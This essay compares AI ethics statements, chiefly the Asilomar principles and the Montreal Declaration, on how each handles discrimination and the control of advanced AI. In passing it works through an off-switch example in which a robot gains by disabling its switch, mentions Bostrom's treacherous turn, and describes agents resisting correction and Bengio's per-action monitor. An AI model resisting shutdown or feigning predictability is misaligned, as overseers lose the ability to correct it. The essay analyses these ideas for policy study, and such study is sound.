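
Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted to delete the word "highly", since "even a lowly autonomous system" should align with human values. In *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), he said that enforcing the principle on present systems would make it easier to solve the harder problem "as systems get more sophisticated". Bengio thought "assured" was too strong a word and would have promised only that developers would do their best.

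Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, described a method that researchers could start testing on simple machines. Her group wanted a robot to be uncertain about its objective and to treat what people do as evidence of what they want. This can give the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action will be worth 10 to the user with probability 0.7 and will do damage worth 20 with probability 0.3. If the robot disables the switch and acts, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it leaves the switch alone and the user knows which case it is, the user will stop the harmful action and allow the good one, so the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

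This advantage depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, the average becomes 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. The robot gains by disabling the switch once e exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent. It also gains less from a human check as it becomes more certain of the objective. The method is less reassuring for a risk score, because a system that learns from people's corrections may also learn their prejudices.

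Bengio connected the concerns through economics, telling Conn that people are more likely to misuse AI, or use it irresponsibly, in a society with a lot of violence and inequality. He therefore considered making AI beneficial for all "very central to the safety question". On this view, principle 15, on shared prosperity, is also a safety measure. The Future of Life Institute later asked readers the same question in a post on that principle. The argument is plausible for misuse, but Bengio distinguished misuse from the danger that an AI system does something its designers did not intend. Even a perfectly equal society could build an agent that resists being switched off. He was also talking about inequality of wealth, which a company could not correct by adjusting an algorithm's error rates.

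Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked the implication of principle 19, which warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". He thought it suggested that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, an idea he called "a distraction" from problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI. The wording partly supports his reading, because it cautions against assuming that AI will stay limited but not against assuming that superintelligence will come soon. Gizmodo's reporter took the message Weld feared from the principle, writing that we should "never, ever, underestimate" artificial superintelligence.

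Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He told the Future of Life Institute that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because they will still be fine if they turn out to be wrong. This holds only if the preparation takes few resources, and Weld objected that attention given to one problem is not available for another.

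None of this reasoning is in the principles. The drafters listed the two concerns side by side, and the text on each could be removed without changing the other. Principle 8 does not depend on principles 19 to 23 or on the references to advanced systems in 9, 10 and 17, and none of the principles on advanced AI depend on principle 8 or the question about fairer legal systems. A few broader principles, such as 6 on safety and 7 on finding out why a system caused harm, cover both concerns in the same wording. The word "especially" in principle 21 suggests a ranking, but the drafters did not say that present harms should wait.

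The drafters could have brought the text closer to integration by applying principle 10 to all AI systems and adding Walsh's reason, that methods which work on present systems will help with more capable ones. Critch's objection to the White House, that some problems may not appear in present systems at all, would then have applied here too. To cover fairness as well, the drafters would have had to say that human values include equal treatment and explain how a method for achieving it would help control an advanced agent.

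### Who attended

Asilomar was already known among scientists for a meeting in February 1975, where 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, discussed the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. They recommended ways to contain the new organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into funding guidelines the following year. Many scientists remember the meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation.

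Blue and Hogan think the 1975 Asilomar meeting was a poor model even for biology, because experts set the terms and the public could only accept them. They argue that the Institute's 2017 meeting was worse. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting and discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas people with financial interests in AI helped run the 2017 one, which dealt with speculative dangers. Paul Berg, who helped organise the original meeting, had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for this approach.

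Blue and Hogan also object that nobody at the conference represented the perspectives of people whom AI harms because of their race, gender or poverty. They name researchers who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker. Their objection is too strong, because the Future of Life Institute's programme lists Kate Crawford on a panel about AI and law and Anthony Romero of the ACLU on one about policy. Blue and Hogan's list of absentees also includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which did not exist until 2021. They put attendance at more than 1,000, while Gizmodo reported "dozens of experts".

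Their complaint about the text is better founded. The principles do not mention discrimination, which is more striking because Romero, the head of a leading civil rights organisation, attended the meeting and signed them.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted "a very diverse set of stakeholders" but also wanted to ground the process in AI developers' knowledge. That is a good reason to invite developers, but a public defender may know better than they do what happens to a risk score in a courtroom. Even a sympathetic blog post, *Future of Life Institute 2017 Asilomar Conference* (2017), called the participants a good interdisciplinary group and hoped for greater diversity at future conferences.

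Blue and Hogan's most general criticism is that the principles promote longtermism and divert attention from present harm. They describe longtermism as a movement to protect people in the distant future by preventing catastrophes. The text only weakly supports the claim that the principles promote it. The word "existential" occurs once, and most of the principles concern research practice, privacy, weapons or the distribution of benefits. The wording alone cannot show whether the principles divert attention from present harm, because that depends on how they affect readers and governments.

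### California and Vermont

In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed all 23 principles without a dissenting vote. Its resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces them in full and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It creates no duties for companies or agencies, and its only practical instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies.

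The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". To show why such principles mattered, the Institute cited facial recognition, drone surveillance and disinformation, and warned that AI might worsen inequality, although the principles name hardly any of these present harms.

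Five years later, Assemblyman Hoover proposed a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows how easily people could read their own concerns into the list. Hoover said that the resolution included "ethical principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability", although no principle requires AI to be fair. The committee's analyst wrote that the resolution did not "speak specifically to the existential threat" described in a recent statement by AI researchers and executives. But the analysis reprints principle 21, which mentions existential risks, and principle 22, which calls for strict control of self-improving AI systems.

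The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. The last entry in Plural Policy's legislative record, *ACR 96* (2023), is the resolution's referral to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August. That same day, a different resolution supporting the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" became final in the legislature. One of the Blueprint's five principles is protection from algorithmic discrimination, so legislators who wanted a statement on fairness had a much clearer text to endorse.

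Vermont legislators heard about the two concerns from different witnesses while considering H.410, a bill on state government's use and oversight of AI. The Vermont General Assembly's *House Committee on Energy and Technology* page for 28 April 2021 lists written testimony from Aguirre and a copy of the Asilomar principles, followed by a presentation from ORCAA, a company that audits algorithms for bias and other problems. ORCAA could offer the committee a method for checking deployed systems, which the principles lack.

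### The Institute's letters, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter began with principle 20, which says that advanced AI should be planned for and managed with care and resources that match its importance, and said this was not happening. An extract in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization". It also extends principle 21 by saying that developers need more confidence that a system is safe as its potential effects grow.

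Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter cited, were among its sharpest critics. In 2021 they had written "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the harms of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI, including exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" misleads people about who is responsible, since "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

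"None" was an exaggeration, because the four also praised the letter's proposal to help people distinguish real from synthetic media, which addresses the second harm on their list. They agreed with the Institute that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either. They proposed that companies disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for what their products do. Disclosure would also help people judge how dangerous a more capable model might be, but a pause on larger models would not have helped workers already filtering the output of existing ones.

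The Future of Life Institute's next joint letter covered present and future harms more evenly. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, published on 25 October 2023 with the youth organisation Encode Justice, has a subtitle about addressing "both present harms and emerging threats". The Institute describes it as a call for three US policies to deal with current and future harms. A licensing authority could at least require evidence from developers before allowing a release, which no Asilomar principle does. It could require evidence about unequal errors from one developer and about resistance to shutdown from another.

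Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one in an interview with Obsolete. He had worked on both, which shows that one person can hold both concerns, but not that work on one helps with the other.

In 2025 the Institute returned to superintelligence in a statement that did not address deployed algorithms. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 early signatures, and the total later passed 106,000. Principle 23 had asked only that superintelligence serve shared ideals and benefit everyone, which any developer could promise. The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on developers and gives the public a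 say, which partly answers Blue and Hogan's complaint about expert rule.

The Institute helped produce a much broader list in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles and repeats some of the Asilomar wording, including the sentence about how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Under the declaration, people should find out who is responsible for a harm as well as why it happened, which improves on principle 7. Several principles deal with deployed products, particularly chatbots that harm children. Others would require off switches and ban designs that resist shutdown.

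The process was also more open to outsiders than the one in 2017. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its supporters include trade unions, churches, conservative media figures and Meredith Whittaker, one of the people whose absence from Asilomar had been criticised by Blue and Hogan. Even so, none of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination. The only reference to "discriminatory" outcomes is in a separate statement that the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, attached to the declaration.

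## The Montreal Declaration

The Université de Montréal presented seven draft principles in November 2017, ten months after a meeting of invited experts produced the Asilomar principles. It then spent a year asking the public how to improve the draft. The final Montreal Declaration of December 2018 addresses discrimination much more directly than the Asilomar principles do, and it does not mention superintelligence or general AI.

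### Seven values and 15 workshops

The university released the draft at the end of a two-day forum on 2 and 3 November. Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, puts attendance at about 400 and reprints the seven principles: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Under the principle of justice, AI developers should seek to eliminate discrimination, including by gender, age, disability and ethnic origin. Under the principle of autonomy, they should help people run their own lives and "control, in a responsible way, the autonomy of computer systems". The quoted wording is vague, but it is as close as either version comes to naming the long-term concern.

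The nine people who wrote the draft included Bengio; Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project; and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Abrassart, Bengio et al., 2018), the project's full report, explains that the committee kept the wording simple so that the public could interpret it and add to it.

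Between February and October 2018 the organisers held about 15 workshops, mostly in Quebec, with more than 500 participants. Some were three-hour sessions in public libraries, open to anyone. Others lasted a day and brought citizens together with researchers, professionals and union representatives.

A library session began with a short introduction to AI and its ethical problems. In small groups, participants then discussed a story set in Quebec in 2025. They wrote the problems they saw on sticky notes and voted for the most important with coloured stickers. Working back from 2025, they proposed measures for 2018 to 2020. They finished by writing the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020. One group of eight, who had discussed driverless cars, chose the headline "First autonomous mobility literacy workshop held".

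One of the 18 stories used that spring resembles Paul Zilly's case. Sylvia has hacked her boyfriend's smart refrigerator so that it ignores his peanut allergy. An algorithm puts her risk of reoffending at 80 per cent and recommends two years in prison. The judge prefers a new rehabilitation programme, on which the algorithm has no data. The organisers listed the issues as the judge's autonomy and critical knowledge. Nothing in the story prompted participants to ask whether the algorithm made more mistakes about some groups than others.

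In the driverless-car story, cars in part of Montreal run in an "altruistic" mode that protects people outside them. Robin secretly switches his partner's car to "selfish" mode, and it severely injures a protester who jumps a barrier in front of it. The story is about whose interests a machine should serve and who may change its settings. An agent of the kind Bostrom described would have its own reason to resist such a change, whether by Robin or the city. None of the 18 story summaries describes a machine that people cannot correct or switch off.

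Abrassart and colleagues chose 2025 because it was near and fell in the middle of a decade in which they expected AI to spread quickly. They knew that framing affects a discussion, and criticised MIT's Moral Machine experiment for reducing the ethics of driverless cars to a single dilemma. Their own stories also narrowed the discussion. Participants could raise subjects that the draft had missed, and the group discussing cars added security against hackers. But a participant with three hours to discuss a story about a refrigerator was unlikely to bring up superintelligence, so its absence from the final text is poor evidence that the public thought it unimportant.

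The stories were also wrong about what AI would look like. Nearly all feature a system built for one job, such as a tutor, a companion for an elderly woman or a recruiter. By 2025 people were using the same chatbot to get help with homework, discuss symptoms and write job applications.

### From seven values to ten principles

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles, divided into 62 numbered clauses.

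| Draft value, 2017 | Final principle, 2018 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 1. Well-being | Still covers all sentient beings |
| Autonomy | 2. Respect for autonomy | No longer mentions the autonomy of computer systems |
| Privacy | 3. Privacy and intimacy | Adds a right to disconnect |
| Democracy | 5. Democratic participation | Adds duties to explain and justify decisions |
| Justice | 6. Equity; 7. Diversity inclusion | Split in two |
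| Responsibility | 8. Prudence; 9. Responsibility | Separates preventing harm from answering for decisions |
| Knowledge | None | Digital literacy and propaganda move to principle 2 |
| None | 4. Solidarity | New |
| None | 10. Sustainable development | New |

Abrassart and colleagues trace five possible new principles to the workshops: diversity, equity, caution, explainability and environmental sustainability. Four became principles, and explainability went into the principle on democratic participation. Solidarity is not among the five, so it may have come from the experts, the online survey or the written submissions.

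Some clauses closely match what participants said. One group discussed AlterEgo, an imaginary classroom assistant that monitors children's attention through electronic bracelets. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, the group asked whether a child would have to live with "his profile" throughout school. Clause 7.4 warns against locking people into a profile, especially in education.

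The drafters did not always follow the workshops. Participants had linked discrimination to diversity and the sharing of benefits to equity, but the drafters put both topics under equity and used the diversity principle for issues such as filter bubbles, monopolies and the make-up of development teams. They also left age and disability out of the list of grounds for discrimination, although the words "among other things" allow for them.

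The clause on controlling the autonomy of computer systems disappeared too. Abrassart and colleagues do not mention this deletion when they describe what the workshops changed. The deletion is hard to attribute to the participants, since most of them insisted that AI remain a tool and that people make the final decision on fundamental matters. Principle 9 retains their demand for human decisions.

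### Equity and reliability

Clause 6.1 requires designers to build and train AI systems "so as not to create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination". No Asilomar principle or Partnership tenet is as direct. Clause 5.2 would have entitled Zilly to a justification of his score in language he understood. Clause 5.5 would have prevented Northpointe from keeping its calculation secret, because it gives everyone access to the code of decision-making algorithms that public authorities use, unless misuse of the code would be dangerous.

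Northpointe might have replied that COMPAS was not AI, since the glossary defines AI as techniques that let a machine simulate human learning. It could also have denied discriminating, because clause 6.1 does not settle whether predictive parity or equal error rates matter more. Clause 9.2's right to a human decision would have changed little, since a human judge sentenced Zilly.

Clause 9.5 is more troubling. If a system is reliable and people used it as intended, the clause makes it unreasonable to blame its developers or users for any harm. The glossary defines a reliable system as one that performs its task as expected, with a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. The drafters described this range as "strictly superior to chance". In ProPublica's data from Broward County, COMPAS correctly classified about 65 per cent of the Black and white defendants, so it would meet the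 numerical standard. A tool that labelled all of them low risk would have been correct for about 53 per cent and would also meet it.

A company whose product violated clause 6.1 could therefore cite clause 9.5 in its defence. The Montreal Declaration asks readers to interpret its principles consistently, but does not explain which of these clauses takes precedence.

The definition works even less well for advanced agents. According to the glossary, the more reliable a system is, the more predictable its behaviour. An agent waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn would appear predictable until it turned, so its developers would have their strongest claim to protection under clause 9.5 just before it did the most damage.

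### Three meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term" could refer to lasting changes in society, to the environment or to more capable machines. The Declaration includes a good deal about society and the environment.

Under principle 4, developers should preserve solidarity between generations. The glossary explains path dependency, in which an old decision continues to shape new ones because change is expensive or people are used to it. For example, a traffic system trained on a city's past journeys might make car travel smoother when the city would do better to replace car travel. Dilhac made a similar point in his testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca, when he urged them to act "before the digital infrastructure is completely established". IEEE's committee on superintelligence had used the same reasoning about early design choices in the programming language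 C. Path dependency could have connected concerns about deployed algorithms with those about future intelligent agents, but the declaration applies it only to social and technical habits.

Principle 10 calls for "strong" sustainability, which rules out using artificial capital to make up for lost natural resources. The glossary warns that greater efficiency can increase total energy use. For example, if a new chip halves the energy needed for each calculation but people run three times as many, the total rises by 50 per cent.

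The Montreal Declaration gives much less attention to more capable machines than to deployed algorithms. It says that major innovations are arriving at an exponentially increasing pace and promises to revise the text as knowledge changes. Its glossary describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act on its environment to maximise a reward. Long-term concerns centre on this kind of system, but the only examples given are the game of Go and a video game.

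According to the preamble, the "first danger" of AI is the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. This warning applies to a court that trusts a risk score too much. Bostrom feared nearly the opposite, that a machine could predict the future well enough to defeat its operators.

Clause 5.7 comes closest to the problem of control. It requires that people can always verify that AI systems "are doing what they were programed for and what they are used for". The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to collect it again would be doing what it was programmed for but not what it is used for. This distinction is also useful for risk scores. However, verification only reveals the problem, and no clause requires that people be able to switch a system off or correct it.

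Clause 8.3 calls for strict tests, open to public authorities, before a system goes on the market, but a dangerous agent might do its damage in the laboratory before then. Clause 8.2 advises restricting access to an algorithm if its misuse would endanger the public and has "a high probability of occurrence". A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe would not qualify, whereas Asilomar's principle 21 would give it great weight. Clause 9.3 reserves every decision to kill for human beings, so an army may not delegate that decision to a machine, but the clause cannot restrain a machine that has stopped obeying.

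### How superintelligence disappeared from the comparison

Abrassart and colleagues partly explain this narrow scope. They saw intelligent machines as "tools developed to accomplish well-defined tasks", and regretted that most people still pictured menacing, conscious machines planning to destroy humanity. They called HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* a fantasy. This is a fair complaint about films, but the argument for the long-term concern does not depend on consciousness. Soares had told the White House in 2016 that the danger came from badly specified goals.

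The project also compared its draft with seven earlier documents. Martin Gibert, Christophe Mondin and Guillaume Chicoisne collected 230 ethical recommendations and sorted them under the seven draft values. They found few major disagreements, except over how far companies should regulate themselves, and suggested that such documents aim for consensus and avoid divisive subjects. They considered the White House report but did not include it.

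They also said the documents were "far from the lyricism and existential considerations" of writers such as Bostrom. This is wrong about two of the seven documents. The Asilomar principles include one on existential risks and another that borrows from Bostrom, and version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* has a chapter on superintelligence.

The sorting method may explain the mistake. None of the seven values clearly covers loss of control, so recommendations on it had to go under another heading or be left out. Under well-being, for example, the comparison cites Asilomar for the view that AI should not benefit only one state or organisation. That wording comes from principle 23, which is about superintelligence, but the comparison applies it to AI in general. Similarly, Gibert and his colleagues welcomed the idea of aligning AI with human values because those values might include compassion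 for other species, and did not discuss it as a way to keep control of machines.

### Objections to the consultation

Abrassart and colleagues list objections they heard during the year. Some people asked whether the Declaration would change anything, or whether there were already too many statements on AI ethics. Others suspected that writing principles for AI was a way of condoning it, and wondered why the university did not focus on criticism instead. The organisers replied that complaining about a technology neither prevents nor influences it, but that critics can help guide it by taking part in public deliberation. This reply is too dismissive of critics, since campaigners for a ban on facial recognition were trying to influence a technology by opposing it.

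Another objection was that the public knows too little to judge such questions. The organisers answered with four conditions for good deliberation: a diverse group, reliable information, moderation and small meetings repeated many times. They also appealed to a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and all judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each has a 60 per cent chance, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 75 per cent. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time, less often than one person.

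The organisers conceded that discussion violates the theorem's independence condition, but claimed that it guarantees the competence condition. A brief introduction and a good conversation can hardly guarantee competence. The theorem also assumes that a question has a right answer, while many of the workshop questions were choices between values. For those questions, Dilhac's simpler argument to parliament, that everyone should have a say in AI because it affects everyone, is more convincing.

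The workshop stories did not cover advanced agents, so the theorem gives even less reason to rely on the workshops for forecasts about such agents. Experts may not forecast much better. Abrassart and colleagues warn that specialists give their own opinions too much weight when predicting where their field is going.

The organisers also fell short of their own standard of diversity, which called for groups that varied in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. Their profile of the participants covers gender, age, education and occupation, but not ethnic origin or income. Men and women attended in nearly equal numbers, but most participants had studied beyond secondary school and were between 19 and 34. At the Maison d'Haïti, teenagers and retired people discussing a smart refrigerator raised questions about affection and home cooking that had not come up elsewhere. This suggests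 how much a different group can add. People with experience of courts or policing might have had more to say about Sylvia's risk score.

Dilhac told parliament that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. One of the Montreal committee's nine members, Pineau, also worked for Facebook, but companies had a much larger share of the seats on the Partnership on AI's first board.

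### One set of values for every system

The glossary defines an AI system as any computing system that uses AI algorithms, so all ten principles would apply to a superintelligence. A superintelligence that discriminated, for example, would breach clause 6.1. Someone could argue that this definition already integrates concerns about deployed algorithms and future agents. Justice and autonomy will still matter as machines improve, and a list of particular future dangers would soon be out of date.

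However, a general value is little help until someone works out what it requires in a particular case. The Montreal Declaration does this for systems that judge people, with clauses on code, justification and discrimination, but has nothing comparable for agents that might resist correction. Several clauses even assume that people can control AI systems, which the long-term concern puts in doubt. For example, clause 9.2 requires a human being to make the final decision, which is possible only as long as the system obeys.

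The Montreal Declaration has no separate material on advanced AI for the deletion check to remove. Removing the material on fairness would take out clause 6.1 and much of principle 5, but would leave the clauses on verification, testing and killing, whose wording covers both concerns. Outside those clauses, the Declaration omits the long-term concern rather than subordinating it, since it never ranks the two.

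The draft principle on autonomy offered a better starting point. A judge who defers to a score and an operator who cannot stop an agent have both lost control of a decision to a machine. The drafters could have cited this loss of control as their reason for requiring that people be able to understand, overrule and halt any system that makes important decisions. However, they deleted the half of the sentence that they would have had to develop to make this argument.

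### Follow-up and Bengio's change of emphasis

The Declaration is not binding. CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated entry by a Barcelona research centre, reports that more than 2,200 citizens and 200 organisations have signed it. On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Université de Montréal (2022) published an activity report on the Declaration's first four years. The report lists projects based on the principles and sets priorities for future work.

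Later projects continued the work on inclusion. In 2023 Université de Montréal announced $13,276 in funding to improve access to AI for people with disabilities, and a theatre company was developing a play about responsible AI. The drafters had promised to adapt the text as the technology changed, but the version of Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* on the project's website still has the ten principles of 2018.

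Bengio's own priorities changed more. Writing in The Conversation after the signing ceremony on 4 December 2018, he discussed autonomous weapons, job losses and discrimination. He described how predictive policing can reinforce its own errors when software marks an area as high risk, more officers go there and report more crimes, and the new figures support the original rating. He wanted governments to make companies use methods that reduce discrimination. He did not mention superintelligence, although he had talked at Asilomar about systems that do things their designers never intended.

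By 2023 Bengio was treating such systems as a possible catastrophe. Two months after the pause letter, he signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that actions with too high a risk can be blocked. The Declaration's tests take place before a product reaches the market, whereas this check would apply to each action, including those of an agent still in the laboratory.

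## The five documents compared

None of the five documents integrates the two concerns throughout, but they fall short in different ways.

| Document | Fairness concern | Long-term concern | Nearest thing to a provision for both | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council's White House report | Pages 30–32; Recommendations 16 and 17 | Pages 7–8 and 23–24; Recommendations 10 to 12 | One subcommittee for AI in use and for milestones | Subordination of the long-term concern |
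| Partnership on AI tenets | Implied by the human rights clause in tenet 6 | Implied at most by "secure constraints" in tenet 6 | "Robust, reliable, trustworthy" AI | Shared wording |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | Chapter 2 | Chapter 4 | Register of systems and their goals | Side-by-side listing |
| Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles | Principles 8 and 11, neither of which names discrimination | Principles 19–23 and parts of 9, 10 and 17 | Principles 6, 7 and 21 | Side-by-side listing |
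| Université de Montréal's Montreal Declaration | Clause 6.1 and much of principle 5 | Absent | Clauses 5.7, 8.3 and 8.5 | Omission of the long-term concern; shared wording in a few clauses |

Under Montreal's clause 8.5, public institutions and companies in dangerous sectors should publish worldwide the errors they find in AI systems. Such a record could warn engineers about unfair scores and agents that ignore instructions, much as the Partnership's incident database covers both fairness and safety for present systems. But the drafters gave no reason for covering both problems, so the clause counts only as shared wording.

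### How the drafting shaped the texts

IEEE's document seems to separate bias from superintelligence because eight committees wrote its eight chapters, so the specialists on each subject could finish without having to agree. But the White House report came from a single subcommittee, and its discussions of superintelligence and fairness are still 22 pages apart. Its one link between fairness and safety is weaker in the executive summary. On page 30, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that practitioners in both fields try "to prevent intentional discrimination or failure" as well as unintended consequences. The summary on page 3 has nearly the same sentence but omits discrimination.

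*Ethically Aligned Design* is the only one of the five documents with detailed recommendations on both deployed algorithms and future intelligent agents. The likely reason is that IEEE used separate committees. A single group of generalists would probably have written less about word embeddings or corrigible systems.

Asilomar's 90 per cent threshold makes it harder to combine issues in one principle. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of participants support a rule on unequal error rates and 95 per cent support a rule on off switches, but only 80 per cent accept an argument that the two are versions of one problem. Both rules would pass as separate principles. A combined principle that includes the argument would fail, because only 70 to 80 per cent of participants would accept all three parts.

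The participants also came from fields with little in common. Patrick Lin told Gizmodo that the meeting was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). Such a group is more likely to agree on a rule than on the reason for it.

However, the threshold explains less than it seems to. The format left room for reasons, since principle 12 justifies control over personal data by "AI systems' power to analyze and utilize that data". The threshold also can't easily explain why the principles do not mention discrimination. It is unlikely that more than a tenth of the participants would have voted against a principle forbidding it, so the omission is probably due to what the organisers and small groups put to the vote.

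The other documents also show that this result does not require a threshold. IEEE's committee members did not have to reach final agreement, and they gave reasons at length, but they gave none for connecting bias with superintelligence. The Montreal drafters sought broad agreement and still wrote a precise clause on discrimination. Bengio's account of the process, republished in Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration*, describes the declaration as "forged on the basis of vast consensus".

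The Partnership's tenets are vague, perhaps because several competitors with different products and legal risks had to agree on them. The more obvious explanation, that companies wrote the tenets and lawyers checked them, is weaker because a company can name bias in a public promise. Google, one of the Partnership's founders, published its own AI principles in June 2018, and one of them commits it to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias".

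Partnership on AI's *About Us* page lists "fairness and inclusivity" among the areas in which the organisation would develop best practices. Members could accept fairness more easily as a subject for study than as a standard for their own products. According to Xconomy, some of the partnership's tenets borrow from two general codes, the Hippocratic Oath and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's laws were an odd model, since many of his stories are about how they go wrong.

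The White House had to rank the concerns because it was telling federal agencies what to do with limited staff and money. The California legislature, which did not have this problem, endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles without ranking them. Ranking therefore seems to come from having to divide up work, not from being a government. The Partnership's experience supports this explanation, since it wrote eight unranked tenets but later had to choose three of its six subjects for its first working groups. Université de Montréal, which had no such choice to make, stated in its declaration that "there is no hierarchy" among the ten principles, although circumstances might give one more weight than another.

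These procedures explain the form of each document fairly well, but not why five different procedures all failed to produce an integrated text. A simpler explanation for all five is that the drafters mostly collected existing opinions, whether from workshops, earlier reports or their own specialties. Hardly anyone had yet worked out a connection between discrimination and loss of control, so drafters working this way were unlikely to produce one.

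### People and phrases that moved between documents

Several people worked on more than one document, so ideas could pass from one to another. The Asilomar principles repeat wording from two documents published in the months before the conference.

| Earlier wording | Asilomar wording |
|---|---|
| IEEE: systems "must be verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" | Principle 6: "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible" |
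| IEEE: after a harm, "it must always be possible to discover the root cause" | Principle 7: "it should be possible to ascertain why" |
| IEEE: respect for "human rights, freedoms, human dignity, and cultural diversity" | Principle 11: "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" |
| Partnership on AI, tenet 1: "benefit and empower as many people as possible" | Principle 14: the same eight words |
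| Partnership on AI, tenet 8: "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" | Principle 4: "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" |

The three IEEE sentences come one after another in a numbered list, which makes coincidence very unlikely. IEEE published them on 13 December 2016, a few weeks before the Asilomar conference, whose organisers had read existing reports to prepare their first list. Members of IEEE's committees may also have brought the wording to Asilomar. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who co-chaired the committee that wrote the IEEE list, signed the Asilomar principles. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, belonged to the same committee, and Jaan Tallinn was on IEEE's committee on embedding values. Both men spoke at Asilomar, according to CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre on existential risk that Price co-founded. IEEE could instead have drawn on unpublished Asilomar drafts,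 so the dates do not show who copied whom.

If the Asilomar principles were drawn from IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, their omissions matter more than what they kept. *Ethically Aligned Design* places the three sentences under its principle on human rights, where it also names the United Nations convention on discrimination against women and includes the convention on racial discrimination in its reading list. It also calls for regulatory bodies to oversee accident investigations. The Asilomar principles mention neither the conventions nor these bodies, and two of the sentences use "should" where IEEE has "must". If the IEEE text was the source, shortening it removed the link between safe AI and equal treatment.

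Francesca Rossi was best placed to connect the documents. She co-chaired IEEE's committee on embedding values, advised the Future of Life Institute and worked for IBM, a founder of the Partnership. She did take an idea from one group to another. The IEEE committee had thought mainly about machines that work beside people, and after Asilomar she argued that value alignment should also apply where a person makes the final decision. Firth-Butterfield made a similar comment about principle 20, which calls for planning and care with "advanced AI". She told the Future of Life Institute that AI would bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'". Both women wanted to extend a principle about future systems to present ones. Because they were commenting on a finished text, their interviews show that the idea was available, but not that the conference rejected it.

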